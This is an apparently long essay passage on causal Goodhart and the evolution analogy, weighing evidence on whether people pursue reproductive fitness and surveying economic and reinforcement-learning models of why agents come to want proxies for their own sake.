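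### Manheim and Garrabrant's three structures

Manheim and Garrabrant draw a graph for each of the three interventions in the teacher example. A shared cause intervention sets *X* in metric ← *X* → goal, and an intermediary intervention sets *X* in goal → *X* → metric. Metric manipulation sets the metric directly, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

The standard examples match these graphs only in part:

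| Example | What breaks the link | Nearest structure |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful sugar | The dose goes beyond its old range | Shared cause, but the harm is extremal |
| Artificial sweetener | Sweetness gets a second cause | Metric manipulation |
| Beetle on a bottle | The female's appearance gets a second cause | Metric manipulation, but not by the beetle |
| Contraception | Something blocks the step after the proxy | None |

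Sugar is a shared cause of sweetness and calories, so a shared cause intervention would change the amount of sugar. Aspartame doesn't, so adding it is not a shared cause intervention. A company would be making one if it put the same large dose of sugar in everything it sells. All its products would then be sweet and high in calories. Any remaining differences in sweetness would come from other ingredients, so they would no longer help a customer find the product with the most calories.

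Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same result in general terms. Once the regulator has fixed *X*, only the error terms still connect the metric with the goal. This happens to some extent when sugar is plentiful, but it isn't why too much sugar is unhealthy. A customer who knew the exact calorie count of every product would be harmed just as much by eating too much.

Contraception resembles an intermediary intervention because it acts on the middle of a causal chain, but the chain runs in the opposite direction. In Manheim and Garrabrant's graph, the goal causes the metric, as learning causes good grades, so intervening in the middle can raise the metric without changing the goal. With contraception, the metric (sex) causes the goal (births), so intervening in the middle lowers the number of births without changing the amount of sex.

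Their verbal definition is looser than their graphs. They write that intervening can change the relation between proxy and goal when the causal path between them is indirect, as it is with contraception. But they also write that the regulator intervenes "to maximize a metric". Some couples may have more sex because they no longer worry about pregnancy, and for them a contraceptive raises the metric as well as blocking the goal. For a couple whose sex life stays the same, even the looser definition doesn't fit.

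### One hundred encounters

These graphs reveal little about motive, as a numerical example shows. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites Einon's estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. Einon was examining the claim that Moulay Ismael, an emperor of Morocco who died in 1727, fathered 888 children.

The 2% may be too low. *The Case of Moulay Ismael* (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014) lists several of Einon's assumptions: women are fertile 12.5% of the time, 8% of women are infertile, the likelihood of conception is 58%, and 15 to 20% of pregnancies fail. Multiplying these gives a little over 5%, so the 2% presumably includes some further reduction. Gould objected that sperm survive about twice as long as Einon had assumed, which would raise the figure further. The argument below works with any of these numbers.

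Suppose the contraceptive is 95% effective for each act. *Maximizing the effectiveness of 1.5 mg levonorgestrel for emergency contraception* defines effectiveness per act as

1 − *P*_T / *P*_NT,

where *P*_T is the probability of pregnancy with the treatment and *P*_NT is what the probability would have been without it. A contraceptive that is 95% effective in this sense removes 95% of the risk from each act. That is different from a yearly failure rate of 5%, which would mean that 5 in 100 users become pregnant over a year of use.

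If births fall in the same proportion as pregnancies, the expected number of births from 100 encounters is

without the contraceptive: 100 × 0.02 = 2,

with the contraceptive: 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1.

If the encounters are roughly independent, as they might be for a man with many partners, the chance of at least one birth falls from about 87% to about 10%. If the chance of a birth per encounter were 5% instead of 2%, the expected number of births would fall from 5 to 0.25. In both cases, the contraceptive prevents 95% of births without reducing the amount of sex.

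Suppose two men each have these 100 encounters and use a condom every time. Assume condoms are 95% effective. One man is a mistaken fitness-striver who wants to spread his genes and believes that condoms protect against infection but not pregnancy. The other wants sex, knows what condoms do and doesn't care whether he has children.

| | Mistaken fitness-striver | Sex-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 100 |
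| Condoms used | 100 | 100 |
| Expected births | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Births he himself would predict | 2 | 0.1 |

Only the last row differs, and it describes a belief, which an observer cannot see. The two men may even choose the same encounters. Suppose that an encounter costs *c* in time and trouble. The striver, who values a birth at *b*, goes ahead if

0.02*b* > *c*.

The sex-seeker, who gets pleasure worth *s*, goes ahead if

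*s* > *c*.

If *s* happens to equal 0.02*b*, they will accept and decline exactly the same encounters, however much the costs vary.

An observer who knew the whole graph from sex to birth, with the right number on every arrow, still could not tell which man was which, because the graph describes the effects of sex and condoms, and those are the same for both men. Taking the condoms away would not help, because both men would behave as before and expect about two births each. A sex-seeker who dreaded becoming a father might reveal himself by having less sex, but an indifferent one would not.

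We could tell the two men apart only by changing what they believe. If both learned that condoms prevent pregnancy, only the man trying to reproduce would have a new reason to stop using them.

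## Do people pursue fitness, even indirectly?

Causal Goodhart fits human behaviour in general only if many people resemble the mistaken fitness-striver. Evolutionary social scientists have argued for decades about whether people pursue fitness at all, and some have tested this by counting people's children and grandchildren.

### Adaptation-executers and fitness-strivers

Human behavioural ecologists study how people's behaviour affects how many descendants they leave in their environment. Many model people as if they maximized fitness, and some have made stronger claims. Crook and Crook, who studied Tibetan marriages between one woman and several husbands, wrote in 1988 that humans are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". That year, Robin Dunbar suggested that the different social systems within a species all come from one underlying rule,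 such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, quotes both statements and disagrees with them. He argues that a mind could not run on Dunbar's rule, just as a computer could not play chess if its whole program were the instruction "win", because the instruction doesn't specify how to get that result. In his view, natural selection gave people many specialized mechanisms, each of which solved a particular problem in the past and none of which represents fitness. The taste for sugar is an adaptation because of what it did for our ancestors, whether or not it helps anyone today.

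Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that people are adaptation-executers and that it is a mistake to treat them as fitness-strivers. Selection could only respond to past conditions, so if someone's behaviour is adaptive now, that is because the present still resembles the past in the ways that some evolved mechanism relies on. They say the mistake is tempting because some parts of the mind do seek goals, by comparing the world with a target and acting to close the gap. Natural selection also involves feedback, so people slip into talking as if selection had a goal and organisms had adopted it.

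Symons gives the example of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently taken up tobacco and cannabis. An Efe smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that would last half a day. Men who smoked tended to own less, and men who owned less were less likely to obtain wives. Symons has no reason to expect evolved brains to respond adaptively to drugs that are new to them, so he doesn't have to look for a hidden benefit of smoking, as someone who expects behaviour to maximize fitness would.

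According to Symons, behavioural ecologists firmly denied that people's striving for fitness was conscious, and argued that people maximize fitness better when they don't know they are doing it. People often make a similar defence in online debates about the evolution analogy, saying that organisms maximize the fitness they *expect*, and that their expectations can be wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. This is very close to the causal Goodhart reading.

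Couples who use condoms don't consciously expect a child. Saying that some unconscious part of them still "expects" sex to lead to children, because it did for their ancestors, only means that they have a drive that used to work, which Symons calls an adaptation. An unconscious striver would differ from an adaptation-executer only if it also took up new ways of leaving descendants when they became available.

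### What each view predicts about family size

If people behave as if they were maximizing fitness, those with more resources should generally have more children. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe how Daniel Vining challenged this prediction in 1986 by observing that high-status families in modern societies did not use their advantage to have more children. Overall fertility had also fallen from more than four births per woman to around two in the countries where the decline began first, even as they became richer.

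Small families are not enough to refute the as-if view. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that maximizing reproductive success is different from maximizing births, and that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced as fast as possible would fail in the real world. If a couple have *n* children, and each of those goes on to have *g*(*n*) children on average, the couple's grandchildren number

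*n* × *g*(*n*).

Having fewer children can raise this total if *g* rises enough. A couple who have two children instead of four will have more grandchildren only if the two have, on average, more than twice as many children each as the four would have had. The as-if view therefore predicts that couples will have close to the number of children that maximizes their grandchildren, or their descendants in some later generation.

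The adaptation-executer view does not predict that modern families will be anywhere near the peak. It predicts little of anything until its supporters specify which mechanisms people have. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) specify one in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*. They argue that wealth among foragers was mostly food. A well-fed mother conceived sooner, and breastfeeding delayed the next conception, so her body turned resources into children at roughly the right rate. Money does not affect ovulation directly in this way.

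People evolved to invest in their own and their children's skills when skills paid off, and modern labour markets reward schooling heavily. Parents respond by investing more in each child and by having fewer children, later in life. Kaplan and his co-authors conclude that this leads to lower fertility and more wealth than would maximize fitness.

*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrialized populations are unlikely to be maximizing fitness, which may be one reason they studied these populations less. It remained open whether small families might increase fitness in the long run, or whether people in conditions more like those of our ancestors came closer to maximizing it.

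### Birth spacing among foragers

!Kung mothers who foraged in the Kalahari had their children about four years apart. In 1978, Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly tried to explain this by modeling how much weight, in children and food, a mother would have to carry if she had babies more often. Blurton Jones later found that short intervals between births strongly predicted child deaths among the !Kung. This looked like a clear case of women having more surviving children by giving birth less often.

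Later evidence has been weaker. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports that later studies of hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung themselves, did not find that women with more births over a lifetime lost more of their children. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, short intervals between births did come with higher child mortality. But the effect was far too small to explain the actual intervals, and a woman would have had the most surviving children by spacing births much more closely.

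Some of the reasons foragers give for spacing births concern a woman's own body or a child she already has. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, quotes a !Kung saying that a woman who has babies in quick succession, like an animal, will always have backache. An Ache woman was told that she wouldn't have enough milk for her older child. If four-year spacing does maximize fitness among the !Kung, backache and concern for a toddler could produce that spacing without anyone aiming to have more descendants.

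Larger samples also suggest that people stop well short of the maximum. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) used surveys from 27 sub-Saharan African countries, covering 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers. With each additional birth a mother had, each of her children's odds of surviving to age five fell by 14%. The proportional drop was larger where fewer children died overall, at 19% in Lesotho compared with 11% in Chad.

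Even so, more births usually meant more surviving children. To see why, suppose that in a family with four births each child's odds of survival equal the average in the sample, 5.9 to 1, and that the odds fall by 14% with each further birth:

| Births | Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 to 1 | 86% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 6.1 |
| 12 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 7.7 |
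| 15 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 0.7 to 1 | 42% | 7.5 |

In this simplified calculation, the number of survivors peaks at about 15 births, when almost half the children die. The highest national fertility rate in the sample was 7.3 births per woman, in Niger. Lawson and his co-authors likewise found that actual fertility was well below the level that would maximize surviving children. They infer that having children has other drawbacks, which the surveys did not measure. For instance, a mother who dies in her tenth labour can't look after her first nine children. The shortfall may therefore mean that the women were not maximizing fitness, or that the researchers' estimate of the maximum was too high.

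### Fewer but better-placed children

The most plausible version of the instrumental reading is that people in rich countries have small families so that each child will have higher status, and so more descendants in the long run. Unlike the man who thinks condoms don't prevent pregnancy, these parents know that contraceptives do, and use them for that reason. They may also be right that status helps people reproduce. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, cite evidence that richer men had more children across a range of pre-industrial societies.

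There is good evidence that brothers can reduce one another's prospects where parents pass on land or livestock. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia. In families that inherited their land, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. In families given land by a government redistribution scheme, the number of siblings made little difference. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* also presents evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and their later success, from church records of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But parents who faced such trade-offs mostly favoured one heir, often the eldest son, and had others in case he died, rather than having fewer children.

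In 1995, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster, John Bock and Sara Johnson tested whether small families maximize fitness in a modern city, using interviews with about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If they did, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren, but they did not. Men with fewer children had better-educated and better-paid children, but not enough extra grandchildren per child to make up for having fewer children. Goodman and her co-authors criticize the Albuquerque sample as opportunistic and possibly biased, since it included only men. The study also followed families for a short time, so it could have missed benefits of status that come later.

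The Swedish study by Goodman and colleagues is a much stronger test. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used population registers to find all their descendants up to 2009. Because some descendants were still young, they estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given that person's age, sex and existing children. They then weighted this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person:

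estimated fitness = Σ (relatedness × expected future children).

A grandchild who could expect to have 1.2 more children, for example, would add ¼ × 1.2 = 0.3.

Growing up in a small family did bring social advantages. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those with at most one sibling had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, were more likely to go to university, and had higher incomes. Their grandchildren still had some of these advantages, although family size explained only 2% of the variation in education in the first generation and 0.3% in the third. The benefits were largest for families that were already well off.

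None of this produced more descendants. Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, with no peak at a moderate number. In terms of the formula above, *g*(*n*) hardly fell as *n* increased. People who grew up in families of seven or more even had slightly *higher* estimated fitness than those from the smallest families. The average person in the study had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximized fitness.

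These results have limits. Healthy or energetic people may have both more children and more successful ones, which would hide a trade-off between the two. Sweden's welfare state may protect children in large families from the worst effects of sharing their parents' resources. The researchers also counted only direct descendants, so they left out the help a childless aunt gives in raising her nieces, which Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness includes.

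James Boone and Karen Kessler argued in 1999 that high status may also make families more likely to survive rare famines and other disasters, when many poorer lineages die out. Sweden between 1915 and 2009 is a poor place to look for this effect. But if this effect is why people limit their families, the benefit comes so rarely that parents could hardly have learned about it from experience.

Later work mostly agrees with the Swedish study. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) used two centuries of genealogical records and found that each additional sibling lowered a person's average lifespan and fitness. This shows that *g* can fall as families grow, but parents can still gain from another birth if it falls slowly. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed the evidence and concluded that modern low fertility is unlikely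 to maximize fitness. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists some hypotheses that also treat low fertility as non-adaptive, including the idea that natural selection has not had time to respond to modern contraception.

### Could parents be making a mistake?

The Swedish results rule out one instrumental reading, that small families are a successful means to more descendants. But causal Goodhart requires an *unsuccessful* means. Suppose that parents wanted as many descendants as possible and believed that high-status children would provide them. They would have fewer children in order to raise each child's status, but the higher status would no longer bring enough grandchildren to make up for the smaller family. This would be a good example of causal Goodhart, and the outcome would match what happened in Uppsala. The mistake would be easy to make, because its consequences take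 several generations to appear.

Counting descendants can't show what motivates parents. Registers record births and incomes, and nobody asked the Uppsala parents why they had two children instead of six. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a recent review, still describes parents in competitive societies as striving "to maximize their children's long-term reproductive success". If this is meant as a claim about motives, it goes well beyond the evidence on fertility.

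There is a simpler explanation of the same behaviour. Goodman and her co-authors describe one evolutionary account in which people evolved to want wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because both used to predict surviving offspring. On this account, parents who pay for university want their children to do well in life, and need not want great-grandchildren. This also fits the common parental advice to finish a degree before starting a family. A parent who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would have little reason to tell a daughter this, since delay tends to reduce the number of children she will have.

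Some parents do choose bad means to an end they care about. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people put off having children to train, find work and look for a suitable partner, and then have fewer than they wanted because fertility declines with age. Someone who wanted three children and had one has failed by their own standards, but their regret does not suggest that they would have preferred ten, which would have been even better for their fitness.

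### What do people do with what they know about reproduction?

Practically every known society connects sex with pregnancy, although accounts of the connection vary. Bronisław Malinowski reported early in the twentieth century that Trobriand Islanders denied that men father children, but later anthropologists disputed how literally the islanders meant this. Several peoples of lowland South America, including the Ache, have held that a child can have more than one biological father. So most people have known enough to have sex in order to have children, and many couples today do.

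Wanting to spread one's genes requires much more recent knowledge. The word "gene" dates from 1909, and Hamilton published his theory of inclusive fitness in 1964. Our ancestors could have wanted children, or a long line of descendants, but they could not have chosen sex as a means to inclusive fitness, because they had no such concept. That would also help to explain why they evolved to want other things.

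Many couples want children so much that they go through repeated, expensive and often painful fertility treatment. Most try with their own eggs and sperm first, which suggests that genetic relatedness matters to them, but many use a donor or adopt if this fails. A woman who carries a baby from a donated egg may pass on none of her own genes, yet she has the child she hoped to raise. But in a survey published in 2022, Zachary Neal and Jennifer Watling Neal found that about 22% of adults in Michigan neither had nor wanted children.

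Sperm donation is a more direct test of whether people want to spread their genes. In the United Kingdom, clinics can use one man's sperm to create up to ten families. If each has one child, the donor gains ten genetic children and doesn't have to spend anything on raising them. A well-informed man pursuing fitness would be eager to donate and would probably pay to do it. But clinics advertise for donors and compensate them for their time, and most men never apply.

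Some men don't donate because they don't want a stranger to contact them in eighteen years or because their partners would object, and clinics reject many who apply. But a man who cared mainly about fitness would consider these obstacles minor compared with having ten children, so men who decline because of them care more about other things. There are exceptions, such as a Dutch donor who had fathered at least 550 children when a court ordered him to stop in 2023. His case attracted attention partly because so few men try to have children this way.

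If people unconsciously strove for fitness and could recognize new opportunities for it, donation should feel extremely attractive to them, as sex does. If their unconscious striving responds only to cues that our ancestors encountered, such as attractive partners and babies, we have no reason to describe it as pursuing fitness rather than executing adaptations.

### Offers that a fitness-striver would accept

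Thought experiments can also separate what people want from what usually comes with it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* presents several. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that serves the same evolutionary function more efficiently, for instance by finding safe places with plenty of food. They also ensure that you will be no less attractive to potential partners. Most people would refuse, for reasons other than concern about their fitness.

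The essay's next question is whether you would still love your children if they could live on in silicon, without genomes. A parent who values the children themselves might welcome this, but someone who valued only gene copies would lose almost everything. The most extreme offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness should accept at once.

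These examples are fairly convincing evidence that fitness isn't people's *only* goal. They are weaker evidence that it isn't a goal at all, since someone could care about their genes and still not want to die for them. People may also refuse strange offers because they don't trust them. The example of children without genomes is the most useful because it removes only the genes and leaves the parent and child alive and together.

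### Did elites plan for their bloodlines?

A critic of the evolution analogy has argued on an AI safety forum that the human case supports the opposite conclusion. Humans have left far more descendants than other apes. Throughout history people have consciously planned to continue their bloodlines, which was arguably the main goal of most nobles. Contraception is weak evidence against this view, because an unwanted child can reduce a person's fitness. Some people also use modern technology to have as many children as kings once did.

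The success of the species is weak evidence about anyone's motives, since wheat has also spread across the world without having any. Contraception can increase fitness, because avoiding a birth at a bad time can leave a woman with more surviving children later. But in Sweden, people with more children had higher estimated fitness across the whole range of family sizes, so this benefit can't explain why they had only 1.7 children on average.

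The argument about nobles is better. Many nobles cared about descendants they would never meet, arranged marriages with heirs in mind, and worried about whether their sons were really theirs. A king who remarried because his first wife had not given him a son was using marriage as a means to descendants. If anyone has pursued something close to fitness, it was probably some of these nobles.

Still, they often wanted to continue a lineage, which is different from maximizing fitness. A daughter carries as many of her father's genes as a son does, but many noble families counted descent only through sons. An illegitimate child is as closely related to its father as a legitimate one, but usually could not inherit his title. In Japan, families without a suitable son have long adopted an adult man to carry on the family name and business. This can preserve a lineage even if the heir is not a blood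 relative.

### Children, lineages and gene copies

People who say they want "descendants" may therefore want quite different things:

| What the person wants | What would satisfy them | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A child to raise | Adoption, or a baby from a donated egg | Donating sperm to strangers |
| A lineage | An heir who continues the name, adopted if necessary | Many unacknowledged children |
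| More copies of their genes | Donating sperm, or helping a sister raise several more children | Adopting an unrelated child |

These desires are hard to tell apart because they overlap in most families. A couple who raise three children of their own satisfy all of them to some extent. Paul Turke, a behavioural ecologist, suggested in 1989 that people have no strong built-in desire to conceive children apart from the desire for sex, but that once they have children, raising them well becomes one of their strongest goals. If he was right, the wish for a child may be less universal than people's love for the children they already have.

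There is strong evidence for the first desire and reasonable evidence for the second, at least among people with something to pass on. There is very little evidence that more than a few people have the third. This leaves some room for real cases of causal Goodhart. For example, a landowner who wants his line to last might have only one child to keep the estate undivided. This could be a case of causal Goodhart, because the line ends if that child has no children. But the goal he fails to achieve is the survival of his lineage, and he might have been content with an adopted heir.

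## Why would selection make people want the proxies for their own sake?

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels argue that our ancestors did not fully understand how the world works, and that selection compensated by making them like things that usually led to offspring. If most people want sex, food and status for their own sake, this could explain why. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that someone with full understanding would likely leave more descendants by wanting only descendants and choosing everything else as a means to them.

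### An option and two signals

In their model, an individual either accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. The individual succeeds if it lives long enough to reproduce, which has probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary with the situation. For example, a meal is worth more in a drought and less if a rival is guarding the food.

The individual can't observe *p* and *q*, but gets a noisy signal of each, *s*_p and *s*_q, and uses a rule φ to turn each signal into an estimate. Crucially, φ must be the same for every signal, so the individual can't trust a clear view of the food more than a hunch about next winter, as an ideal reasoner would.

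Success has a utility of *x* and failure has none. Accepting the option also has a utility of *y*, whatever happens afterwards. If *y* is zero, the individual eats only because food helps with survival and reproduction. If *y* is positive, the individual likes eating for its own sake. The individual accepts when

*y* + φ(*s*_p)*x* > φ(*s*_q)*x*.

Only the ratio of *y* to *x* affects this choice, so we can set *x* to 1. If δ is the difference between the two estimates, φ(*s*_p) − φ(*s*_q), the rule is to accept when

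*y* + δ > 0.

The ideal rule would be to accept whenever the true difference, Δ = *p* − *q*, is positive. Selection can't give the individual this rule, but it can favour the *y* that leads to the most successes. Samuelson and Swinkels show that this *y* satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0,

where E stands for the average. The condition concerns cases in which the individual is exactly torn. If accepting were better on average in those cases, individuals with a slightly stronger liking would accept more often and succeed more often, so selection would increase *y*. It would stop once accepting and rejecting were equally good, on average, in the cases that feel like a toss-up. (The argument assumes that Δ does not fall, on average, as δ rises.)

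A *y* of zero meets this condition if options that look equally good to the individual really are equally good on average. That is true for anyone who processes signals flawlessly. For anyone else it would be a coincidence, because errors in one direction would have to exactly cancel errors in the other. So wanting only the outcome is optimal if, and "generically only if", the individual processes signals flawlessly.

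The best *y* therefore depends on the individual's errors about an act, and it can be zero even when the act is very valuable. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from our enjoyment of sex that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

A taste is much easier to evolve than better beliefs, which selection could in principle have given people instead. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour whichever group does better, however complicated the reasons. An inborn understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would take far more trial and error. People also can't learn such things quickly enough for themselves, and even several generations of plenty don't rule out a famine next year.

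### A forager and some fruit

In one of their examples, a forager finds fruit that varies in quality, with *p* equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She can judge *p* perfectly. If she leaves the fruit, her chance of success, *q*, is always 1/3. Her impression of *q* is pure noise, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but she treats it as accurate.

Without a liking for fruit, she eats when *p* is higher than her impression of *q*. That impression averages 1/2, which is too high, so she leaves a lot of fruit that she should have eaten. For a given difference *t* between her two estimates, the true advantage of eating is on average

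E[Δ | δ = *t*] = 1/6 + *t*/2.

When she is torn, *t* is 0 and eating is better by 1/6. Substituting −*y* for *t* and setting the result to zero gives *y* = 1/3. She succeeds 50.0% of the time with no liking for fruit and 52.5% with the best level of liking. A forager who knew *q* and wanted only success would succeed 55.6% of the time.

For any true value of *q*, the best liking is 1 − 2*q*, which is zero only when *q* is 1/2 and becomes a dislike when *q* is higher. The argument doesn't depend on the forager overestimating *q*. In another of their examples, the individual is right on average about both probabilities, and selection still favours a dislike of the option.

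### Too few children to learn from

Wanting the proxies can help people learn what is good for their fitness faster than they would by counting their children. Someone who likes certain nutrients gets feedback at every meal, whereas someone who cared only about actual offspring would have a very small sample to learn from. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers individuals in a bandit problem, which is like choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. He shows that they can adapt quickly to the odds if their utilities reflect how much each outcome adds to expected offspring, even if they use a rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities.

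Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. Option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more offspring, or picks at random if they tied. The chance of choosing A is

(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (4/9) = 2/3,

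where 4/9 is the chance of a tie. Two trials of each option would raise this only to about 74%.

An individual born with a taste for A always chooses correctly and has 5/3 offspring on average after the trials, compared with 14/9 for one who experiments once. If reproduction is asexual and both lineages start at the same size, the lineage with the taste will be about twice as large as the other after ten generations.

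These models make the strong assumption that each person has a single utility function. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas and distinctions from other work on evolution, and that including them would give a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. But the problem of small samples doesn't depend on a single utility function, since a collection of separate drives, such as Symons describes, would also help with it.

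### Old information and new information

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models selection as a principal, called Nature, and the individual as its agent. Nature has information about whatever stayed constant long enough for selection to respond to it, such as the value of fatty food. The individual has information about local conditions, such as where the prey is today. Nature can't communicate with the individual, but it can determine what the individual wants.

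If individuals knew everything relevant, selection could simply make them want offspring. But nobody is born knowing that the match between two people's immune systems affects the health of their children. Instead, people seem to like the smell of mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own. Selection could also attach a reward to the correct action in every possible situation, but this would require an immense list and leave individuals nothing to infer. Rayo and Robson think it more realistic that selection builds information from the evolutionary past into fixed wants, which individuals combine with what they find out for themselves.

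In their simplest example, fitness depends on how close an action *a* is to some ideal amount, which we can take to be the ideal amount of fat to eat. Fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. Past conditions suggest an amount *s*, and the individual's own evidence suggests *t*. The best choice is a weighted average,

λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*,

where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from the past. Someone who knows only *t* will choose this amount if their utility is

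fitness − (λ / (1 − λ)) × (*a* − *s*)².

Suppose *s* is 10, *t* is 4 and λ is 3/4. The best choice is 8.5. Someone who wanted only fitness would eat 4, because their own evidence points to 4. Adding the extra term, with a weight of 3, raises their choice to 8.5. They then choose the richer diet because they like it, without having to believe that it is good for them.

The same idea may explain why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although Rayo and Robson say that rivers are more dangerous overall. Fear could be enough to keep people away from large carnivores, because they seldom had a good reason to approach one. But people often have good reasons to cross a river, so it was better for selection to leave more to the individual's judgement.

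Taken literally, both models predict people who want to reproduce, but who also want food and sex and will give up some expected offspring for them. This is less extreme than the view that people care nothing for fitness. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, individuals do worse if *x* is not positive. In the example from Rayo and Robson, a person's utility excludes fitness only if that person's own information is worthless by comparison. Since our ancestors had no concept of fitness, the desire for success in these models may in practice have been a desire for children to raise, which is itself a proxy.

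### Artificial agents that do better with the wrong goal

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested a similar idea with simulated agents that learn from rewards. They scored each agent's fitness separately from the reward it learned to pursue, then searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness.

In one experiment, food was in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every time step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalized thirst. But if avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agent didn't eat often enough.

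In another experiment, food appeared in closed boxes, but only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function encouraged the agent to open boxes. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty ones and was ready to eat as soon as the food arrived.

The most dramatic result comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent had to find worms at the ends of three corridors, and could see a worm only when it was in the same place. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent's model of the world had no way to represent where it had already looked. The researchers compared three agents over 10,000 time steps:

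| What the agent received rewards for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating worms | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating worms and, with much more weight, actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent that wanted only worms got stuck because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. The proxy made up for this by keeping the agent moving. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same task for longer and found that an agent with better memory, which could keep track of where it had looked since its last meal, ate about 55% more than the agent with the proxy.

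They also varied how many moves ahead an agent could plan. The agent could see the worm from anywhere and never needed to plan more than eight moves ahead to reach it. An agent rewarded only for worms wandered at random when the worm was farther away than it could plan. A reward for actions it had not taken recently made it explore systematically.

At a planning depth of zero, the proxy made no difference because the agent acted at random regardless of its reward. At intermediate depths, the proxy helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more moves ahead. At a depth of eight or more, an agent rewarded only for worms already behaved optimally, so no proxy could improve its behavior.

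Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward again at every planning depth, so their result doesn't show that proxies disappear as agents become more capable. They did not take an agent with a strong liking for novelty, improve its planning and see whether it kept exploring when it could have gone straight to the worm. An agent whose reward stayed the same would have had no reason to drop the proxy, and could have used its better planning to find more novelty.

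### Pain as a pre-computed answer

Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxies also save computation. If a child who cared only about spreading its genes stubbed its toe, it would have to work out how a damaged toe might affect its chances of reproducing many years later to see why this was bad. A child who dislikes pain can skip this calculation because selection, over many generations, has already favored people who dislike pain.

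This argument holds even for a child who knows all the relevant biology, because the child would need time to apply it and would have to do so again for every bump and scrape. Limited planning had the same effect in the worm experiment, where the agent knew exactly where the worm was but couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues expect training that favours simple or fast algorithms to favour proxies for this reason.

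### What happens when people learn the truth?

Our ancestors' ignorance helps explain why people have these wants, but learning the truth doesn't make the wants go away. Suppose someone tells the forager that her chance of success without the fruit is exactly 1/3. She still likes fruit, and so she eats whenever

*p* + 1/3 > 1/3,

which is practically always. She eats even when *p* is 0.1 and she knows that leaving the fruit would be safer. Her success rates under each combination of taste and knowledge are:

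| | No liking for fruit | A liking of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| She guesses *q* | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| She knows *q* | 55.6% | 50.0% |

Learning the truth makes things worse for the forager with the liking, because the liking was the right size to correct errors about *q* that she no longer makes. Her beliefs about the fruit and her chances are correct, but she wants something besides success. Selection would eventually reduce the liking if later generations also knew *q*, but she can't reduce it by reasoning, because she reasons from the wants she has.

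Knowledge can still change what she does. If she learned that *q* was 0.6, she would leave any fruit for which *p* was below about 0.27, because the loss would outweigh the pleasure. In the same way, someone who learns that sugar causes diabetes may eat less of it because they want to be healthy.

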